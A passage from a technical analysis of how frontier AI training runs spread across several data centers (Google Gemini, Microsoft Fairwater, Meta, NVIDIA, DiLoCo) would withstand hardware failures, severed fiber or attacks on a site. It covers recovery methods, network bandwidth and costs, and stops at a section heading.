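Since 2023, Google has used data parallelism to train individual Gemini models across several data centers at once. Its technical reports describe how it divided the work and recovered from hardware failures, but they don't give the distances between the data centers, which makes it hard to judge how well such a training run would withstand a strike.

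### What crossed the network

The first of these models was Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini 1.0. Google's *Gemini* report (2023), which is unrelated to the checkpointing system of the same name, describes training it on TPUv4 chips in superpods of 4,096. Each superpod has its own fast network and an optical switch that can regroup cubes of 64 chips in about ten seconds. Google split the model across chips only inside a superpod. It used data parallelism between superpods, including those in different data centers, so the long links mainly had to carry gradients.

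Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 in much the same way. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the run was synchronous and used several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, spread across several data centers. Google doesn't give the number of pods, but even two would contain 17,920 chips, more than Meta used for Llama 3.

*Gemma* (2024) gives more detail about the same arrangement in a much smaller Google model. Google trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 16 pods of 256 chips. Each pod held 16 copies of the model, each spread over 16 chips. The chips within a copy exchanged intermediate results over the pod's own network, and Google used the wider data center network only to combine gradients across pods. A pod can add up the gradients of its 16 copies before sending them out, so the outgoing traffic depends on the size of the model and not on how many chips the pod has or how much text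 they process.

A company like Google can handle that traffic. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters, exchange gradients at 16 bits each, and take five seconds per step. Each site has to send the other 16 trillion bits per step. If the exchange could run throughout the step, a link of 3.2 terabits per second would be enough. Google sells its cloud customers connections in increments of exactly that size, according to *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* (Koley and Singh, 2026). A real link would have to be somewhat faster, because the chips produce gradients only during the backward pass. For Gemini 1.0, Google's software scheduled the exchanges to overlap with computation as much as possible, and the time per step varied very little.

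Google also had most of the network already. Koley and Singh say it includes more than 10 million kilometers of fiber on land and under the sea, built over 25 years for search, video and cloud computing. They explain that Google spreads AI work over several campuses because moving data is far easier than moving electricity, and demand for computing often exceeds the power available at one site. They don't mention protection from attack as a reason.

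### Gemini 3 and later

Google has published less about its more recent runs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the model was trained on TPUs using JAX, a library for numerical computing, and Pathways, which coordinates large numbers of chips. It doesn't give the number of chips or data centers, or explain how the run recovered from failures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers back to that card, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) is mainly about misuse and loss of control. The Gemini 2.5 report appears to be the latest in which Google explained how it divided a Gemini run.

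The company has been more open about what its networks can do. Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026), in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, write that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center, and more than a million across several sites, into a single training cluster. A million chips would require at least eight data centers of that size. Siman-Tov and Singh (2026), in *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric*, write that the new Virgo network connects pods of chips, while the older Jupiter network extends very large runs across sites. Both sources describe products, and neither names a model that Google trained on a million chips.

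### How far apart the data centers were

Lockwood quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google trained the first Gemini "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites." If Kurian meant separate campuses, one strike might not have reached all of them. But Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear.

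There is even less reason to assume that the data centers used for Gemini 2.5 were far apart. Google mentions only "multiple datacenters" and has not confirmed Epoch AI's estimate that they were neighboring buildings. The run's success doesn't show how far apart they were, since synchronous data parallelism can also work between distant cities.

Koley and Singh's more recent account clearly involves separate campuses, since it describes long-distance links between them. But "AI workloads" could mean reinforcement learning or answering users' questions rather than pretraining.

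### Recovering from a copy in memory

During the Gemini 1.0 run, Google kept redundant copies of the model state in the chips' working memory. After a hardware failure, it restored the run from an intact copy instead of reading a checkpoint from storage. Google writes that with periodic checkpoints alone, it could not have kept goodput (the share of time spent on useful new training steps) high at this scale.

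As in Meta's later system, the run could restore the missing state from a healthy copy of the model, so it had to repeat very little work. Google also kept a few cubes in each superpod free for maintenance and as spares, so a replacement was often nearby.

Goodput, the share of time spent on useful new steps rather than repeated ones, rose from 85 to 97 percent for Google's largest training job. Over a 100-day run, that increase would have cut the time lost from 15 days to three.

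### Continuing with fewer slices

For Gemini 2.5, Google added a form of elastic training that divides the chips into groups called slices. When hardware in a slice fails, the system drops that slice and continues training with the others. Google previously had to wait ten minutes or more for healthy machines to take over. The new method reduces the delay to tens of seconds, and training continues at about 97 percent of normal speed while the slice recovers.

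The difference is large because hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. With three interruptions an hour, ten-minute waits would waste half the run, while 40-second waits would waste 3.3 percent of it.

That is close to what Google reported. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. About half of the remaining 6.6 percent went to dropping and restoring slices, and the other half to rare cases in which the elastic system failed. Google doesn't describe those cases. About 4.5 percent of the computed steps were repeats because engineers rolled the model back to fix a problem or replayed part of the run. Goodput was therefore about 89 percent by the definition Google used for Gemini 1.0. This doesn't mean the newer method was worse, since the rollbacks were for debugging the model and the two runs may have differed greatly in size.

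Google also improved its handling of silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without crashing. In earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and Google then had to discard and repeat many steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the system immediately repeated any suspicious step and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed a hardware fault. The same check could help after a strike if chips at a damaged site came back with unstable power or poor cooling.

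Dropping a slice still stops the whole run briefly, because every chip has to wait while the system detects the fault and reorganizes the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, criticizes the method for this. In its simulations, goodput with elastic slices fell from 88 percent on 150,000 chips to 58 percent on 1.2 million.

### Losing a whole site

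Google built both methods for small, frequent failures. A speed of 97 percent after losing a slice suggests that the slice held about 3 percent of the chips, which would be roughly 1,100 chips in a run on four pods. If the same run were split equally between two sites, losing one site would remove 17,920 chips.

The run could continue only if the surviving site had a complete copy of the model state. Gemini 2.5's training could continue after losing any ordinary slice, so no single slice can have held the only copy of anything essential. But the second copy may have been in the same building as the first. Lockwood writes that Google kept several copies in one superpod for Gemini 1.0, though Google didn't specify their location in its own account of its training infrastructure.

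The optimizer state could be a particular problem if a site is lost. For Gemma, Google divided this state among many chips to save memory, and did not specify whether each pod held a full copy. If two sites each held only half of it and one site was destroyed, the other would still have all the parameters but would need a checkpoint to continue training exactly as before. A developer could avoid this by keeping the full optimizer state at each site, which would use more memory.

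Copies in working memory also disappear when the power goes off. Two neighboring data centers may depend on the same substation. If one attack cut power to both, every copy in memory would be lost even if all the chips survived, and the developer would have to resume training from a stored checkpoint.

If a complete copy did survive, the remaining site would still have to change how it trained. *Decoupled DiLoCo* describes elastic slices as reducing the batch by leaving out the lost slice's share of the text. Leaving out 3 percent hardly matters, but leaving out half would make the gradients noisier, and engineers might have to adjust the size of the updates. Alternatively, the surviving chips could process the missing half of each batch after their own. Each step would then take about twice as long, but the model would learn from the same amount of text per update as before. Meta's small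 experiments with missing replicas give some reason for optimism about training on the smaller batch, but they did not test the sudden and lasting loss of half a frontier run.

A site might also fail piece by piece. In the Gulf, fire, water and power cuts disabled equipment at different times. If a damaged site lost its cooling and its slices shut down one after another, the system might stop to reorganize each time. Twenty separate interruptions of 40 seconds would add up to about 13 minutes, which is minor compared with the loss of the site. A bigger danger is that so many failures in a short time could trigger one of the rare cases that the elastic system couldn't handle. Engineers could reduce both risks by giving the system a way to drop an entire site with one command.

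None of this would replace the lost chips. The spare cubes Google kept while training Gemini 1.0 were a small part of each superpod, enough to cover broken machines but not the loss of a data center.

### Losing the controller

A single Python program directed each of the Gemini runs described in the 2023 and 2025 reports. Google calls this a single-controller design. The program has an overview of all the chips, which makes it easier to drop a failed slice or find a faulty chip. The design also makes the site running the program more important to the run than its share of the chips would suggest.

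Suppose a run has two equal sites and the controller is at the first. If a strike destroyed the second site, the controller could drop that site's slices and continue training. If the strike destroyed the first, the second site might have half the chips and a complete copy of the model, but no controller to direct them. Engineers would have to start a new controller and connect it to the remaining chips. Training could then resume from the last completed step if the chips had kept their state in memory, but the engineers would have to load a checkpoint if the software had cleared that memory when the controller disappeared.

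A broken connection between the sites could have a similar effect without damaging either of them. The controller couldn't distinguish a destroyed site from an unreachable one, so it would drop the second site in either case. That site's chips would then sit idle until engineers repaired the link or started a separate run there. Koley and Singh describe dividing Google's long-distance network into sections with independent control systems, so that a fault in one doesn't bring down the others. This would make a complete loss of contact less likely, but it doesn't provide a second controller for the training run.

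A standby controller would cost almost nothing compared with tens of thousands of TPUs. It would need an up-to-date record of the run's progress, including its position in the training data, and permission to take over the chips. It would also need storage, security and scheduling services that didn't depend on the lost site. That kind of dependence affected even undamaged AWS servers in the Gulf. Google has not said where its controllers ran or whether it had a standby for them in another data center.

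## Microsoft's Fairwater sites and the fiber between them

Microsoft's two newest AI campuses, which share a design called Fairwater, are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. They are roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) apart (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so an attack on one would not damage the other. Microsoft has built a dedicated fiber network so they can work on the same job.

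### The two campuses

Atlanta, which Microsoft counts as the second Fairwater site, opened first. It began operating in October 2025, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, and two more buildings followed in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), which relies partly on satellite images, estimates that the campus has 636 megawatts of power for computing equipment and the equivalent of 769,000 H100 GPUs, about 47 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.

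Microsoft announced in June 2026 that it had finished its first Wisconsin data center, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists the campus at 369 megawatts, with computing power equivalent to 446,000 H100s. A second data center there should be ready in 2028. Casey's *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports that Microsoft has also replaced its plan for nine further buildings with one for seven larger ones. Another project, in Kenosha, would be about eight miles from the campus. An attacker would probably have to hit it separately, but it might depend on the same regional power supply as the campus.

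These sites are a small part of Microsoft's construction. According to Hess (2026), in *Microsoft's AI buildout*, the company announced 88 new data centers in July 2026. It isn't clear from that total how many belong to Fairwater.

Microsoft packs the chips within each campus as tightly as it can. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* explains that longer cables mean longer delays, so the company stacked the racks on two floors to keep the cables short. This speeds up training but puts more of the hardware within reach of a single attack.

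### What Microsoft says the network can do

Microsoft calls the network its AI WAN (wide area network). The company deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for it, some newly laid and some acquired years earlier, and increased its total fiber mileage by more than 25 percent in one year. Network operators often count each strand of glass in a cable separately, so a 288-strand cable about 420 miles long would count as 120,000 miles of fiber. Microsoft hasn't explained how it counts fiber miles, or how many separate routes connect Wisconsin and Atlanta.

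Lockwood's *Multicluster training* reports that Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud and AI division, said in 2025 that the network supports up to 400 terabits of bandwidth. If two sites could use all of it, presumably 400 terabits per second, they could exchange the gradients of a trillion-parameter model in 0.04 seconds. But Microsoft says it designed the network for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters. At 100 trillion, each exchange would take four seconds, nearly as long as a typical training step. Microsoft would then need either much more bandwidth or a method such as DiLoCo, which exchanges results far less often.

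Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, described Fairwater as "a network of sites supporting that one job." The sites could do this without sharing one pretraining run. For example, Atlanta could pretrain a model while Wisconsin generated data for it. Microsoft also presents the network as a way to assign pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation to sites with room. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* similarly describes Microsoft matching each phase to sites with suitable latency and bandwidth.

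Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, predicted that developers would have to train across regions, but said that "nobody's really run into that problem yet." He was not describing a run that Microsoft had already completed.

### Evidence from actual runs

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have described a pretraining run that spanned both Fairwater campuses. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) confirms that the company trains frontier models on Fairwater supercomputers, but it covers the network inside each cluster. Microsoft trained its own MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 GPUs in one "logical cluster at one site," according to Lockwood. In a 2026 training benchmark on Fairwater infrastructure, Microsoft again used 8,192 GPUs, far fewer than one campus holds.

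OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025, on more than one cluster. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* says only that the model was trained on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers. In a later talk, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, explained that no single cluster had enough computing power available, so "we had to go to multicluster training." Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* reproduces the remarks, which don't include the distance between the clusters. Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI paper that mentions jobs occupying "multiple datacenters in the same grid." In North America, "grid" could mean one utility's territory or a network covering half the continent.

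Tootoonchian said that the next tenfold increase in scale would mainly require fault tolerance, and that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what the old system could handle. A run so hard to keep going in normal conditions might not have survived the sudden loss of a cluster.

Meta has published more about its own multi-building runs. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has trained models on 100,000 GPUs across several buildings at once since Llama 4. About 11 percent of the traffic passes between buildings, and 99 percent of those messages arrive within 85 microseconds. Light travels about 17 kilometers through fiber in that time, so the buildings must be fairly close. Meta expects to need to train across regions more than 200 kilometers apart, because single locations can't supply enough power. So far, Li and colleagues have studied such distances only in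 simulations and on a test system with up to 500 kilometers of fiber wound on spools.

The clearest public demonstration of training across distant sites is NVIDIA's 2025 test. The company first trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model on 3,072 GPUs in a Chicago data center, then with half of the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The two sites together trained the model at more than 96 percent of the single-site speed, so a run that took 100 days at one site would take about 104 days at two.

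A signal needed 21 milliseconds to travel to the other site and back. It should cross two thousand kilometers of fiber in about 10 milliseconds, so the cable probably followed a much longer route, or equipment along the way added delay. The delay hardly slowed the training, because NVIDIA cut the transfers into chunks and sent them while the GPUs were computing. The GPUs at each site also combined their gradients before sending them to the other site, as in Google's Gemma run.

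Each site in the test had less than a tenth as many GPUs as Meta's Llama 3 cluster. NVIDIA didn't report how long the run lasted or test what happened if one site dropped out. A larger cluster would also need a faster link, because more GPUs finish each step sooner unless the batch grows with them.

### Whether each site keeps a whole model

In its test, NVIDIA divided the optimizer state among the GPUs within each data center but kept a complete copy at each site. If Chicago had failed, Ashburn would have had everything needed to continue training, although its software might not have been able to do so automatically.

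Meta's multi-building runs used fully sharded data parallelism, which doesn't offer this protection. Each GPU stores only a slice of the parameters and collects the others just before it needs them. Li and colleagues explain that GPUs collect some of these slices from other buildings. If one building were destroyed, the others would lose access to its slices and have to load them from a checkpoint. A hybrid version keeps a full copy of the parameters in each building and sends only gradients between buildings. The fault-tolerant system that Meta tested on 98,000 GPUs works this way.

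Mixture-of-experts models, which contain many subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them for each token, make the choice harder. With data parallelism, the sites have to exchange gradients for all the experts, so adding experts increases the traffic. A pipeline between sites sends only activations, and Li and colleagues found that pipelines became the better choice as the number of experts grew. But a pipeline stops when a site is lost, so the layout that uses the link most efficiently may also be the most vulnerable. A developer could keep data parallelism by paying for more bandwidth.

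### A ten-gigawatt run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's hypothetical 23-site project shows how much bandwidth a very large training run would need. The sites are in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and could together supply 10 gigawatts. A rack of 72 GPUs needs about 196 kilowatts, including cooling, so the project could run about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs.

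In 100 days, that would be enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. Training would take 1.8 million steps, so each step can take 4.8 seconds. The sites would share the work through data parallelism.

The sites are connected in a ring by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The software cuts the gradient into 23 pieces and assigns each piece to a different site. For each piece, running totals travel toward the assigned site from both directions, and every site along the way adds its contribution. The assigned site then sends the finished sum back around the ring. Each link carries about one full gradient in each direction, no matter how many sites there are.

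At 16 bits per parameter, the time for one exchange is:

- Size of the gradient: 72 trillion × 16 bits = 1.15 petabits
- Sending time at 6 petabits per second: 1.15 ÷ 6 = 0.19 seconds
- Signal travel: 4,800 kilometers × 5 microseconds = 0.024 seconds
- Total: about 0.22 seconds

That is 4.6 percent of a 4.8-second step. Epoch AI had set a limit of 5 percent, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the calculation assumes that the chips sit idle during the exchange, while those in NVIDIA's test kept computing.

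The racks have enough network ports for this. Even the smallest site would have about 1,530 racks with a combined capacity of 44 petabits per second, and it would need only two 6-petabit links, one to each neighbor.

The result depends heavily on batch size. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens per step, extrapolating from research on how large a batch can grow before extra text stops helping much. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches that small, the same chips would finish a step in less than 0.3 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange would add about 80 percent to the training time unless the chips could overlap it with computation. A developer in that position would need faster links or less frequent exchanges.

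### What the fiber would cost

Burying fiber in the United States costs about $53,000 per kilometer. One pair of fibers can carry about 51 terabits per second, so each link needs about 120 pairs. The fiber and its casing add only $6,700 per kilometer. Installation and materials for 4,800 kilometers cost roughly $290 million.

Each site also needs about 240 optical switches, at a little over $20,000 apiece. The switches for all 23 sites cost about $120 million, which brings the network to $410 million. Amplifiers along the route would add a few million dollars. Epoch AI estimated the cost of building the data centers at $90 billion, excluding $150 billion for the racks, so the network would add about half a percent to the construction cost.

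Permits could be a bigger obstacle than the price. A cable through many states needs approval from many authorities, and the estimate doesn't include the cost of the delay. The design has only one ring, with no spare routes.

### Why companies spread out, and why they prefer not to

Microsoft says its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites are far apart because of where land and electricity are available. NVIDIA and Meta also cite limits on power. None of these three companies mentions attacks as a reason, and neither does Google.

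Epoch AI gives several reasons why power is easier to get for smaller sites. Existing plants often have a few hundred megawatts to spare, but rarely several gigawatts. Utilities hesitate to build expensive new lines for one customer that might go bankrupt or need less power than expected. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months. A sudden change in demand at a ten-gigawatt campus could also destabilize the grid. Even the largest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

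However, a company with many sites has harder engineering problems and must find skilled workers and deal with different regulations in each place. A single campus is also more likely to suit future training methods, because it can run anything a distributed system can, while a method that needed constant communication might not work between distant sites. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest campuses they can power, and to join distant sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts.

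Construction plans fit this expectation. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest campus operating in November 2026 had about 1,037 megawatts of computing power, and the five largest planned campuses will each have more than 1,500. The largest of these is Fairwater Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

A company looking for electricity will usually expand where more is available, even if this leaves most of its chips in one place. A government that wanted protection from attack would have to limit the size of each site, which might mean turning down cheap power.

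### How much one site represents

The following table shows how much capacity each layout would lose if its largest site were disabled.

| Layout | Sites | Largest site | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's test | 2 | Chicago and Ashburn equal | 50% |
| Fairwater, mid-2026 | 2 | Atlanta | 63% |
| Fairwater, planned for 2028 | 2 | Wisconsin | 78% |
| Epoch AI's design | 23 | Largest single plant | 8% |

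The Fairwater shares are approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If its figures for the two campuses were off by that much in opposite directions, Atlanta's current share could be as low as 47 percent or as high as 77 percent. The 2028 figure assumes that Atlanta stays the same size and that Microsoft adds no other sites, but Microsoft plans to connect more Fairwater sites, which would reduce Wisconsin's share. The shares cover only these two campuses, although the network also reaches some of Microsoft's older supercomputers.

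In Epoch AI's design, each site has between 3 and 8 percent of the total capacity. But in two cases, a pair of power plants is about a kilometer apart or less. If one attack could disable both plants in a pair, the design would effectively have 21 sites, the largest with about 9 percent of the capacity.

### Severed fiber

Cutting every cable between Wisconsin and Atlanta would interrupt a shared synchronous run without damaging any chips. Either campus could then continue the run alone if it had the whole model and software that could continue without the other campus. The other campus could do other work, such as experiments, until the link was restored.

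Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to try covert sabotage before open attacks, and a severed cable could look like an accident. Nobody can closely guard thousands of kilometers of fiber. But crews can usually repair a cut cable on land within hours or days, while the Gulf data centers were still out of service after eight months. An attacker would have to keep cutting cables to cause a comparable delay.

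A ring can tolerate one cut because the sites would still form a connected line. Running totals could travel from both ends to a site in the middle, which would send the finished sum back. Each link would still carry one full gradient in each direction, so an exchange would take the same 0.22 seconds or so. But the software would have to reorganize the exchange. If it kept the original order and sent the missing link's traffic the long way around, the other links would have to carry twice as much, and an exchange would take at least 0.4 seconds, or more than 8 percent of a step.

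Two cuts in different places would split the ring into two groups. With elastic training, the larger group could continue training, and the smaller one would wait or train separately.

Destroying sites could have the same effect if the cables ran through the destroyed buildings. The other 22 sites would still form a line after the loss of one, but losing two that weren't neighbors could split the remaining 21 into separate groups of 10 and 11. If all the sites were the same size, the attack would destroy less than 9 percent of the chips, yet the run could use only 11 of the 23 sites, or 48 percent of its original capacity, until engineers reconnected the groups.

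Extra links across the ring would reduce this danger. Using Epoch AI's cost figures, another 1,000 kilometers of fiber with the same capacity would cost about $60 million, not including switches. The owner could also route cables around the data centers so that a strike on the buildings would not cut them. Even a much slower backup line would help with copying checkpoints or with training methods that need little communication.

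Software can quickly move traffic to spare routes. OpenAI helped develop Multipath Reliable Connection, a protocol for its clusters that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and avoids a broken one within microseconds. Conventional networks can take seconds or tens of seconds to find a new route. During one frontier training run, OpenAI restarted four important switches without having to coordinate with the team training the model.

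OpenAI describes the protocol working inside data centers, where those paths use many different cables and switches. Between cities, hundreds of fibers may lie in the same trench, and one excavator could cut them all. Software could not route around that cut unless the sites also had a second cable on a different route.

### Atlanta's dependence on the grid

The Atlanta campus's power supply is another weak point. Microsoft chose the location partly for its dependable grid and expects electricity to be available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows for about 53 minutes of outages a year. It therefore left out the usual on-site generators, backup batteries, and duplicate power connections for its GPUs. Microsoft says this saves money and let it open the site sooner.

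This is a reasonable choice for ordinary outages, because a training run that saves checkpoints every few minutes would lose little from an hour without power. But the 99.99 percent figure doesn't cover a deliberate attack on the grid. Damage to the lines or substations supplying the campus could shut down every GPU there and erase the copies of the model in memory. The campus has some energy storage, but Microsoft describes it as a way to smooth sudden changes in the GPUs' power use, not as a backup.

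Microsoft mentions leaving out these safeguards only for the GPUs. If the storage and network equipment still had backup power, the site could send its latest checkpoint to Wisconsin after the GPUs had stopped. Batteries for the GPUs would allow a few more minutes to save a final checkpoint, but they couldn't keep a 636-megawatt campus training through a long outage. Generators could, but they would need the capacity of a power station and a steady supply of fuel.

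## DiLoCo and training over slow links

Conventional training between distant sites needs links that can carry a full set of gradients every few seconds. Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which needs much less bandwidth because each group of chips trains alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results with the others.

A project using DiLoCo could join its sites without laying new high-capacity fiber, and it could keep training over a slow backup line if an attacker cut the main cables. In Epoch AI's hypothetical ring of 23 sites, each link has to carry an average of 240 terabits per second in each direction. Exchanging results every 100 steps would reduce that to 2.4 terabits per second, and a single pair of fibers can carry about 51 terabits per second. The resulting model may be somewhat worse, and researchers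 have measured this effect only on models far smaller than the one in Epoch AI's design.

### One round of DiLoCo

Each group of chips in DiLoCo is called a learner. A learner holds a complete copy of the model and can contain thousands of chips, which train together in the conventional way. In a project with several sites, each site could be one learner. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. All learners start with the same parameters.
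2. Each learner trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary update rule (the inner optimizer).
3. Each learner subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The learners exchange these differences and average them.
4. A second update rule, the outer optimizer, treats the average as a gradient and applies it to the starting parameters. Every learner copies the result and begins the next round.

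If M is the number of learners, θ_old the shared parameters at the start of the round and θₘ the parameters of learner m at the end, then

Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ).

If the outer optimizer only subtracted Δ, the new parameters would be the average of the learners' parameters. Douillard, Feng and colleagues found that this worked poorly and got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

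Suppose two learners train a model with a single parameter, which starts at 10. After H steps, learner A has moved it to 9.4 and learner B to 9.0. The differences from the starting value are 0.6 and 1.0, so the average difference, Δ, is 0.8. Plain averaging would give 9.2. With momentum, the outer optimizer keeps a running total v, which is 0.9 times its previous value plus the new Δ, and subtracts 0.7 times v from the parameter. In the first round v is 0.8, so the parameter becomes 10 − 0.56 = 9.44.

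Both learners start the second round at 9.44. If A reaches 9.04 and B reaches 8.84, the average difference is 0.5. The running total is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.22, and the parameter becomes 9.44 − 0.85 = 8.59. It has moved further than either learner moved it, because both rounds pointed in the same direction. (Nesterov momentum adds a look-ahead correction that this example leaves out.)

### Total traffic and peak traffic

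The differences contain one number per parameter, as gradients do, so exchanging them every H steps instead of every step divides the total traffic by H. But the learners still send all the differences at once, and in the original method they stop computing until the exchange is complete.

In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients and five-second steps, conventional training needs a link of at least 3.2 terabits per second. If H is 100, the learners exchange the same 16 trillion bits only every 500 seconds, an average of 32 gigabits per second. On a link of exactly that capacity, however, each exchange would take another 500 seconds, and the chips would be idle half the time. To limit waiting to 5 percent of the time, the learners would have to finish each exchange in about 26 seconds. That requires a link of about 610 gigabits per second, roughly a fifth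 of what conventional training needs, even though total traffic is 100 times lower.

Simulations in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) show the same effect for a 405-billion-parameter model with an assumed step time of 26 seconds. Conventional training needed 126.5 gigabits per second of bandwidth to keep the chips computing half the time, while DiLoCo with H = 100 needed 2. To keep them computing 95 percent of the time, conventional training needed 323.8 gigabits per second and DiLoCo needed 33.9.

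### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) reduced the peak by dividing the model into fragments of three layers and exchanging one fragment at a time. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, the learners would exchange the first at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still gets 100 steps of training between exchanges. A model with 24 layers has eight three-layer fragments, so the peak falls to an eighth.

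The learners also keep training during an exchange. After sending a fragment, they train for a few more steps and then merge the shared result with what they have learned in the meantime. Delays of up to ten steps raised the loss (the model's average prediction error) by less than 0.2 percent. The team recommends a limit of five steps, because longer delays saved little more time. With five-second steps, this limit allows 25 seconds for each transfer.

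Finally, the learners compress each number they send to four bits, and the receiver adds the numbers at 32 bits to avoid accumulating rounding errors. Sending four bits instead of 16 cuts the traffic by another factor of four, which makes the total reduction 400-fold when H = 100.

In the largest comparison of the full method, the team trained a billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens, once with conventional training and once with Streaming DiLoCo. Conventional training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, while Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes. Over a link of one gigabit per second, conventional training would have taken 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo less than nine. On an infinitely fast network, training would have taken just under seven hours. Both models ended with the same loss. On three standard tests, the Streaming DiLoCo model did slightly better on two and about two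 points worse on the third. However, the experiment used only two learners, and learners become harder to combine as their number grows.

DiLoCo also needs extra memory, because it keeps a copy of the shared parameters from the last exchange and the outer optimizer's running totals. In the original version, this adds about two thirds to the memory needed for parameters and optimizer state. Streaming DiLoCo can keep most of this data in the servers' ordinary memory and load one fragment at a time onto the accelerators. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this adds about 2 percent to the memory used on the accelerators.

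### The cost in model quality

The 2023 experiments used models with 60 to 400 million parameters, which was very small even then. In the main test, eight learners trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower scores mean the model is less uncertain about the next token. Conventional training with the same amount of data, computation and time reached 15.30. Using smaller batches and eight times as many updates improved the conventional result to 14.72, but took eight times as long.

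Lengthening the rounds from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Adding learners beyond eight brought little further benefit. A run that began with eight learners and finished with four did about as well as one that began with four and finished with eight. This is mildly encouraging for a project that might lose half its sites, but the reduction was planned and the models were small.

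Charles and colleagues tested whether the results would hold for larger models. They trained models of seven sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, tuning the settings for each, and used those runs to predict good settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. The learners exchanged results every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the final loss was than with conventional data parallelism.

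| Parameters | 1 learner | 2 learners | 4 learners | 8 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Compared with conventional training, DiLoCo did worse with more learners and better with larger models. With two learners, it beat conventional training at 2.4 billion parameters and above. Part of that advantage comes from the outer optimizer, which a single site could also use. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo did exactly as well with two learners as with one, so splitting the run in two did not measurably worsen the result.

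The results for four learners are less reassuring, because the gap with conventional training shrank steadily up to 2.4 billion parameters but then stayed at about 0.3 percent. Based on the curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to the smaller models, four learners should have caught up at around 4 billion parameters. They hadn't at 10 billion, possibly because the team didn't tune the two largest models directly. The same curves predict that eight learners would catch up at around 10 billion parameters, but the published comparisons at that size include at most four learners.

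These small percentages matter because large increases in computing reduce the loss only slightly. According to the fitted curve for conventional training, closing a gap of 0.3 percent takes about 6 percent more computing, and closing a gap of 1.1 percent takes about 25 percent more. A developer with four sites might therefore need 106 days to match a 100-day conventional run. With eight sites the delay could be longer, unless the gap continues to shrink at frontier scale.

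Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. It treats going from one learner to eight as equivalent to cutting training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued, 10,000 learners would need six times as much computation as centralized training. That increase matters for a network of volunteers, but a project protecting itself against strikes would more likely have a handful of large sites.

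### The dispute over fine-tuning

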